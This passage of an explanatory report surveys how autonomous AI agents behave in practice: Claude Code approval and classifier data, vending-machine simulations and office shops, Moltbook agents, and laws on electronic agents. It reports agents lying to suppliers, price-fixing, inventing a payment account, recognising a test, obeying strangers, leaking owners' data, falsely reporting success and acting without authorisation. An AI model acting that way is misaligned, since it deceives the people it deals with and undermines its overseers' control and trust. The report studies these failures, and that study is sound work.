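On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. It also stopped to ask about vague requests (13%) and to get missing passwords or other access (12%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Claude itself classified these reasons from the sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

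Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the 99.9th-percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which is close to 42 minutes. Users also have good reason to check on an agent sooner if it has a 50% chance of failing. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the steady growth of the longest turns, which didn't jump when new models came out. This suggests that users were gradually giving existing models longer tasks.

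The data from other companies' agents are broader but less detailed, since Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, not whole sessions. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for simple ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

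A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around 10 actions, sometimes more than 100. Messages from experts in the subject set off about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices.

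The follow-up excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody waits for the answer. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. Agents are also likely to run longest without a person in these sessions, so the figures for interactive sessions probably understate how much coding agents do unattended.

### When software does the approving

Claude Code asked before each action by default until August 2026, when the default changed for most individual users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, would check them instead. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,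 Claude Code returns to manual approval. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

The company argued that manual approval had become a formality. Users accepted 97% of permission requests, but most of those were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they paid more attention to plans than to individual commands.

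Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers paid less attention as they handled more requests, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

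The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Data from actual use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

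The switch removed many human interventions without changing the model. Under the definition used here, Claude Code became more autonomous the day its default changed, even though software now checked it more strictly than most people had.

### The model or the arrangement around it?

That episode supports the view that autonomy is a property of the scaffold, its settings and the people nearby, taken together. Feng and colleagues' example also supports it, since the same agent can operate at any of the five levels. Anthropic takes a middle position, calling autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

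Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models are probably part of the reason, although the product and its users were also changing. Training also affects when a model stops to ask. GPT-5 kept addressing a user in a test that had none, so some habits persist in settings where they no longer apply.

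However much help a model tends to need or request, whether it gets any depends on whether someone is there and whether the scaffold is set to pause for a response. A poor model with every approval switched off will run unattended until it stops, and may cause damage that its owner has to repair. Autonomy therefore describes a particular run or way of using a model, so calling a model autonomous is incomplete without saying how people use it.

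Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents an algorithm whose core was found by an internal Claude model on October 16 with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions on a list, each like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can hold at once. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Many results in computer science depended on the assumption that the time needed must grow exponentially with n, which the algorithm disproved.

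"No human input" applies to finding the core algorithm. It doesn't settle who did the rest:

- **Choosing the problem.** Computer scientists had studied 3-SAT for half a century, and the assumption that it takes exponential time was famous. People had therefore identified the question and its importance long before the run, whoever or whatever put it to the model that day.
- **Setting up the run.** A language model does nothing until other software calls it. People had to train this one and provide the computers, and at some point somebody started the process that led to the run. If they started many runs and reported the one that worked, that choice was theirs as well.
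- **Checking the result.** A core algorithm still has to become a complete proof that others accept. OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation on October 26, with a proof verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lean can confirm that each step follows. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what computer scientists mean by 3-SAT.

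The phrase can still be accurate. Choosing a goal beforehand doesn't count as an intervention, and neither does checking an answer after the agent has finished, unless the checker sends it back for correction. If nobody corrected or guided the model between the start and the discovery, the search was fully autonomous in the sense used here. It was also unusually easy to leave the model alone, because a wrong idea in mathematics only wastes computing time. An agent working in a company's live database can destroy records with a wrong command.

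## An AI shopkeeper in simulation and in a real shop

A shopkeeper deals with other people and can lose money, unlike an agent working on a mathematical proof. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, has had language models work as shopkeepers in a simulation and in real shops.

### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated business with one vending machine, $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods, stock the machine, set prices and collect the earnings.

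A simple scaffold passes the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The agent can search the web, send and read email, check its balance and its storeroom, and keep notes. It gives instructions for physical work to a second agent, which takes the place of a human helper. Each tool use moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

Other software simulates the suppliers and customers. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler's address, GPT-4o writes the reply using information about that company from the web. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, charging 10% more cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The program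 then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products on offer, and adds random variation.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for 10 days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold goods at their wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played once, for five hours.

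| Shopkeeper | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 |

Results varied greatly between runs of the same model. Sonnet had by far the best average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average depended on one good run, and its other four runs failed within days without a sale. Even the low scores make the agents look better than they were, since an agent that did nothing for 12 days would still have $476.

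### Orders that had not arrived

Most failures began when an agent made the small mistake of trying to stock the machine too early. It told its helper to do so on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, but the goods sometimes arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agents treated the error as a crisis and rarely recovered, whereas a person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

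In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods, then sent increasingly urgent legal threats, ending with a demand for $30,926.50 within one second. After a similar misreading, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action in words instead of calling the tool. One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of unproductive messages, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales.

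Memory is an obvious possible cause, because the scaffold drops the oldest part of the history once it exceeds 30,000 tokens, and language models tend to do worse with longer inputs. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day its sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.167, which they took as evidence that long inputs could not be the whole explanation. But that figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory took 111 days to fill. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81.

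Their other evidence is stronger. They gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones, which is hard to explain if forgetting was the main problem. Its performance also declined over time with the smallest memory, so long inputs can't be the only cause. Checking the storeroom twice in one day also doesn't require a long memory.

### A harder version, and an agent that recognized the test

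Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to a simulated year and scores the agent only on its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines.

By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those balances exclude computing fees, which were $810 for a simulated year with Astra and $104 with Sol. Deducting the fees would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times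 Astra's score, though Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than having a person play.

According to *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a related test, it is hard to tell from final balances alone why agents succeed or fail. The records of individual runs show that agents made some of the money dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. In a version where several agents compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that this doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

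In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, had come 12th. The model recognized the simulation and recalled from the *Vending-Bench* paper that every product had an elasticity and a reference price. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also ordered in small quantities, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

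### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the messaging service the company used.

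The shop had real customers and used real money, but part of it was staged. Andon Labs' employees acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its email tool couldn't send real email.

The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

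Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One customer asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noted that the date was April 1, invented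 a meeting in which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

### New tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on December 18, reports that the business did much better in its second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

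Several of the new tools addressed earlier mistakes. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could use a real web browser to compare suppliers. Payment links let it collect money before placing an order. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a product request. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes.

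A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, and financial decisions required its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A separate agent for custom clothing and merchandise worked better, and many of its products made a decent profit.

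Staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Claudius offered a customer work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both the old and the new arrangement. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

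### Real businesses in 2026

Andon Labs had already installed machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store with human employees and an AI manager called Luna.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and acted only after a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna made the recommendation after repeated warnings and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, although headlines announced that an AI had fired a person.

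The store was losing money in September, but Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that its employees were content. Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the store beyond marketing Andon Labs in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. If Barmann is right, the losses are partly an advertising expense and a poor measure of Luna's skill.

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm for an agent called Mona to run. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café as a success in its title, and Distill Intelligence puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor. However, the sales figure doesn't show whether the café made a profit, and a new café run by an AI attracts curious visitors.

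The newest test allowed no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business. Every one lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up as follows:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
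|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Few new businesses make a profit within 77 hours, so the test mainly measures how the agents spend money before they have customers.

### What people still did

In the original simulation, a program did the restocking and nobody corrected the agent. The system prompt for version 2 also tells the agent to expect no additional help. In the office shops, people did all of the following:

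- They delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.
- They made the purchases. Even in the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a person before buying.
- They built the tools and rewrote the instructions when something went wrong.
- They corrected false beliefs and stopped illegal plans, and they restored Seymour Cash to its post after the disputed election.

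Restocking was part of the plan from the start. Claudius could request it by email, and Andon Labs charged an hourly fee, as a contractor would. The corrections are a clearer sign of limited autonomy, because Claudius didn't request them and often didn't seem to recognize that it needed them. Some came from customers who were also trying to trick it.

### The two kinds of shop compared

One weakness seen in the simulation reappeared in the real shop. In both settings an agent started from a false belief, escalated when contradicted, and appealed to the authorities, the FBI in the simulation and Anthropic's security staff in the shop. A date sometimes helped the agent recover in both settings, though Gemini gave a correct explanation and Claudius invented one. The simulation also showed that an agent could sell more than a person and still earn less. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items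 to the human player's 344, but its prices were too low.

The first simulation could not have predicted the discounts, because its customers were simulated by a formula and could not negotiate. They also never had to ask where to send a payment, and none proposed an onion contract or rigged a vote. Andon Labs added complaining customers and cheating suppliers to version 2 after running real machines, so any resemblance between version 2 and those earlier shops is partly built in.

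The later results seem to conflict. Claudius was too generous with its customers, which Anthropic attributes to Claude's training to be helpful, while newer models in the simulation lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Agents may behave differently with real people, but the difference might equally come from the models or the instructions. Claudius ran on older models and dealt with friendly colleagues. The simulated agents faced suppliers that might cheat them, and their prompt specified that only the final bank balance counted.

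The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend is just as hard to explain. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and it says customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals. To find out how much the model mattered, Anthropic would have had to run the old and new models with the same tools and similar customers.

The real shop was also a single run, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed causing trouble. A single run can show that an agent is capable of inventing a payment account, but not how often agents do so. In the first simulation, Sonnet, the best model, finished with more than it started with in three of the five runs, so someone who watched one run at random would have had a 40% chance of seeing it fail to make money.

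## Agents on a social network: separating their acts from their owners' acts

Anthropic and Andon Labs could read the messages Claudius sent and received, so they could usually tell which decisions came from a person. Outsiders see only what an agent publishes, so on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, it was hard for them to know whether an agent had posted by itself. People could do much more on the site than observe, although *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the homepage called it "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe".

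### How a post came about

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs continuously on an owner's computer or a rented server and connects a language model to the owner's messaging apps, files and tools. Plain text files hold whatever distinguishes one agent from another. SOUL.md describes its personality and values, MEMORY.md keeps notes from earlier sessions, and HEARTBEAT.md lists recurring tasks. The agent can edit these files itself.

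A timer called the *heartbeat* wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how this led to posts on Moltbook:

1. The owner installs Moltbook's instruction file and confirms the agent's registration by email and with a post on X.
2. Following those instructions, the agent adds a Moltbook check to HEARTBEAT.md.
3. When the check is due, the agent downloads the current checklist from Moltbook's server.
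4. It works through the checklist. It reads recent posts, may comment on one, may write one of its own, and then stops until the next heartbeat.

After the second step, nobody has to be at the keyboard. But an owner could still influence a post in several ways:

- **Standing instructions.** The owner can write opinions, topics and a posting schedule into the agent's files.
- **A direct request.** The owner can message the agent at any time and ask for a post, with or without supplying the words.
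- **Everyday use.** An agent that also handles its owner's documents and email may draw on them when it writes.
- **Impersonation.** Anyone with an agent's access key could send text to Moltbook under its name, with no model involved.

A direct request counts as human intervention in the sense used here, but instructions written before the agent starts are part of setting its goal. A post written by a person impersonating the agent isn't the agent's act at all. An agent that posts freely may still be following a standing instruction to act independently. For example, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints a configuration file that grants an agent "FULL autonomy" and adds, "Act on your own judgment. Do not wait for human input."

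### The first claims and the first doubts

More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts discussed whether the agents were conscious. Others announced a crustacean-based religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete, or seemed to propose a private language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

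*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects the doubts that soon followed. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media reported that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The Network Contagion Research Institute concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or AI had written the posts.

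The number of registrations was also a poor measure of activity. The site displayed about 1.6 million agents on February 2, but *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 20,894 that had ever posted.

### Telling agents from owners by their timing

Li thought that the ambiguity could be resolved with the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person who prompts an agent will do so at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation* (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

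CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap.

A CoV of 0 means perfectly even spacing. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and ignored the timing of comments, because agents may comment in reaction to others. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which Li considered enough to classify them.

| Class | CoV | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
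| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li could classify only the 18% of accounts that posted often enough. Of these, Li treats the top two classes (15.3%) as autonomous and the bottom two (54.8%) as human-influenced.

Two invented accounts, Tidepool and Barnacle, show how the measure works. Each has posted five times, which gives four gaps.

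| | Tidepool | Barnacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 22 |
| Mean gap | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 9.2 |
| CoV | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Li's reading | autonomous | human-influenced |

Now suppose that Tidepool's owner wrote a cryptocurrency advertisement and told the agent to publish a version of it every four hours. Tidepool ran without intervention, so the label "autonomous" is correct in that narrow sense, but its owner chose the message and the schedule. Suppose also that Barnacle's owner installed the agent and never mentioned Moltbook again. The label for Barnacle is then wrong, because Barnacle chose its own topics and the 22-hour gap occurred only because the owner's laptop was shut.

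Such errors could be common. An agent that posts every half hour, but runs on a laptop that is switched off for eight hours each night, has a CoV of about 1.9. An agent also looks irregular if it chooses whether to post each time it wakes. If it wakes at regular intervals and has the same probability p of posting each time, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it must post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to fall below 0.5. An agent that posts at half of them has a CoV of 0.71 and is classed as mixed, even if no person ever contacts it.

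Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts, and that the study had no accounts whose true status was known. Post content and owner profiles also showed no significant association with timing. The method therefore depends mainly on evidence from after the security breach, when Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login.

That evidence is weaker than it first appears. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and infers that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular accounts over the following days to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before their operators did. The reset applied to every agent, so somebody presumably had to reconnect even the regular ones, and an early return may show only which owners were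 paying attention. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

### Where the famous posts came from

Li also looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines. None began with a clearly regular account. The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from a mixed account, but such posts were about one-seventh as common after the restart, and Li takes this as a sign that people had been driving them. Talk of "my human" echoed Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The evidence on secret languages was unclear.

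This weakens the claim that the posts were spontaneous, but it doesn't show that people wrote them. Topics also fade when their novelty wears off, and the mix of accounts that returned after the restart differed from the mix before it.

Li describes the first post on the consciousness theme, about error correction in several fields, as consistent with careful human composition. Li's description matches a post by an agent called Dominus. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software was posting for Dominus that night, though its owner could still have chosen the subject.

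### Too fast for a person

Lewis replies to Li that irregular timing doesn't prove human authorship. An agent may wake early because another account mentioned it, retry after hitting a rate limit, or go silent because its owner has run out of paid tokens. Lewis therefore looked for agents that posted too fast for a person to have typed the text. One of them, eudaemon_0, made 6,224 comments in eleven days, including two of more than 700 characters each, posted less than a millisecond apart.

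Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same combination of speed and irregularity in a larger sample of 1.3 million posts over 40 days. They examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, with a CoV of at least 0.7, but they posted or commented in rapid bursts that plainly came from software. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Their analysis included comments, which Li had left out, so it doesn't directly test Li's classes, but it does show that software can have very irregular timing.

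But speed shows only that a machine did the posting. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample, almost all of them on February 5. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, although their comments were more varied than that would suggest. If Li is right, the accounts were fully automated and carried out one person's plan.

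### How much of the owner is in the agent

Moltbook linked agents to their owners' X accounts, which let Luo and colleagues compare the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on 43 features, such as topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owners had left the public description blank.

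Luo and colleagues think that much of the resemblance comes from everyday use rather than deliberate instructions. That is plausible, but a blank public description doesn't mean the private SOUL.md file was blank too. Their other main finding is better evidence of agents acting without instructions. About 35% of the agents revealed personal information about their owners, such as their occupation, health or finances, that was not in the agents' public descriptions. Some owners may not have minded, but probably few asked for it.

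*When Agents Talk* (2026) puts more weight on configuration. It calls the agents "not fully autonomous" and compares them to programmable personas, though it says some owners leave them considerable latitude. Moltbook's operators also influenced the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instructions. Agents responded at once to hard limits, such as a cap on how often they could post, but ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. One edit to a file on Moltbook's server could therefore suddenly change the behavior of thousands of agents without any decision by their owners.

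Even so, ideas passed from one agent to another. Lewis traced the spread of *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet. An agent called AI-Noon assisted a Muslim household in Singapore and had religious material in its configuration. It compared the practice to error correction. Then eudaemon_0, which was helping its owner build a security tool for agents, applied the idea to checking who had written and reviewed a piece of software. Other agents then used the word in more than 4,600 posts and comments, 69% of which named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0.

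That may be the clearest case of agent culture on the site, and it still began with two owners' interests. It may also be unusual. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) analyzed the same dataset and found that taking part changed individual agents little and that they developed no lasting shared points of reference. The two findings are compatible, because a word can spread widely for a few days without lasting.

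### Agents of Chaos

Public posts don't show what prompted an agent to act. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, could see much more because they ran the agents themselves. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, each with an owner, an email account, stored files, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run commands. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents as colleagues, strangers or adversaries. The aim was to find out what could go wrong, so the study gives no failure rates.

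The agents sent email, installed software and managed files without step-by-step help, but they could not reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. Shapira and colleagues place them at level 2 of Reuth Mirsky's scale from 0 to 5, although they were taking actions suited to level 4. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave out private information or started processes with no end point. Others reported success when a task had failed. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and announced that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. The agents also resisted some manipulation, and one warned another about a suspicious request.

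The agents were less independent than their setup allowed. People initiated most of their actions. The heartbeat and other scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even after repairs the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal over time. They tended to ask for detailed instructions on work they could have continued alone, and one did so even though it had been told to act autonomously. However, they also took damaging actions without consulting their owners.

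Attribution was difficult even with this much access. Two agents once seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their alarmed owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. In another case, an owner asked an agent named Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it, and Ash published its account of the email incident on Moltbook. A later passage about this case describes Ash as having "autonomously posted" a document that named six researchers without their consent. If this was part of the same request, the owner asked for the post, but Ash chose to include the names.

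### Who answers for it

Shapira and colleagues use the email incident to ask who was at fault. The stranger made the request, and the agent carried it out. The owner had not restricted what strangers could ask for. OpenClaw's developers had made it possible to give an agent such broad access, and the model's developer had trained a system that gave in under pressure. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars may each divide the blame differently, and Shapira's team doesn't choose among their views.

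Knowing that no person intervened wouldn't settle whether an act was the agent's or its owner's. Tidepool's owner is an obvious person to blame for the agent's advertisements, even if it ran untouched for months. Barnacle's owner never asked for any particular post, but did connect the agent to a public site and leave it running. The agents in the study also had no reliable way to verify who was giving them orders, so an agent's act is weak evidence that its owner wanted it done.

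Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action sets off another's. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents acted together against the AI platform Hugging Face in ways nobody had authorized, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Shapira and colleagues ask developers and owners to state at least what human oversight an agent has, what that oversight can realistically achieve and which failures it would miss.

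## Laws that define acting without human intervention

Shapira and colleagues left open who was to blame when their agents caused harm. Lawmakers and officials have had to answer narrower versions of that question, and some first had to define acting without human intervention. An American law on electronic contracts, a Pentagon directive on weapons and the European Union's AI Act each contain such a definition. The definitions differ in what a person would otherwise have done: reviewed a transaction, chosen a target or determined an output.

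### Contracts that no person has read

Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. A federal law passed in 2000 has a rule similar to the Act's on contracts made by software. The Act gives electronic records and signatures the same force as paper ones and does not change the rest of contract law. It applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this agreement from their behavior.

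The Act defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". The drafters give the example of an online bookseller whose computer takes and confirms a person's order without anyone at the bookseller looking at it. Both sides can also be automated, as when a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer accepts.

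Section 14 makes such deals valid. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". It also lets a person and an electronic agent form one. Without this rule, a party that regretted a deal might argue that there was no contract because no human had agreed to it.

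The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Section 9 therefore attributes an electronic agent's acts, such as placing an order, to the person using it.

In 1999 the drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that later agents might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The definition depends on the absence of human review, but the comment uses "autonomously" in roughly Russell and Norvig's sense of relying on experience.

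### When a personal agent buys the wrong thing

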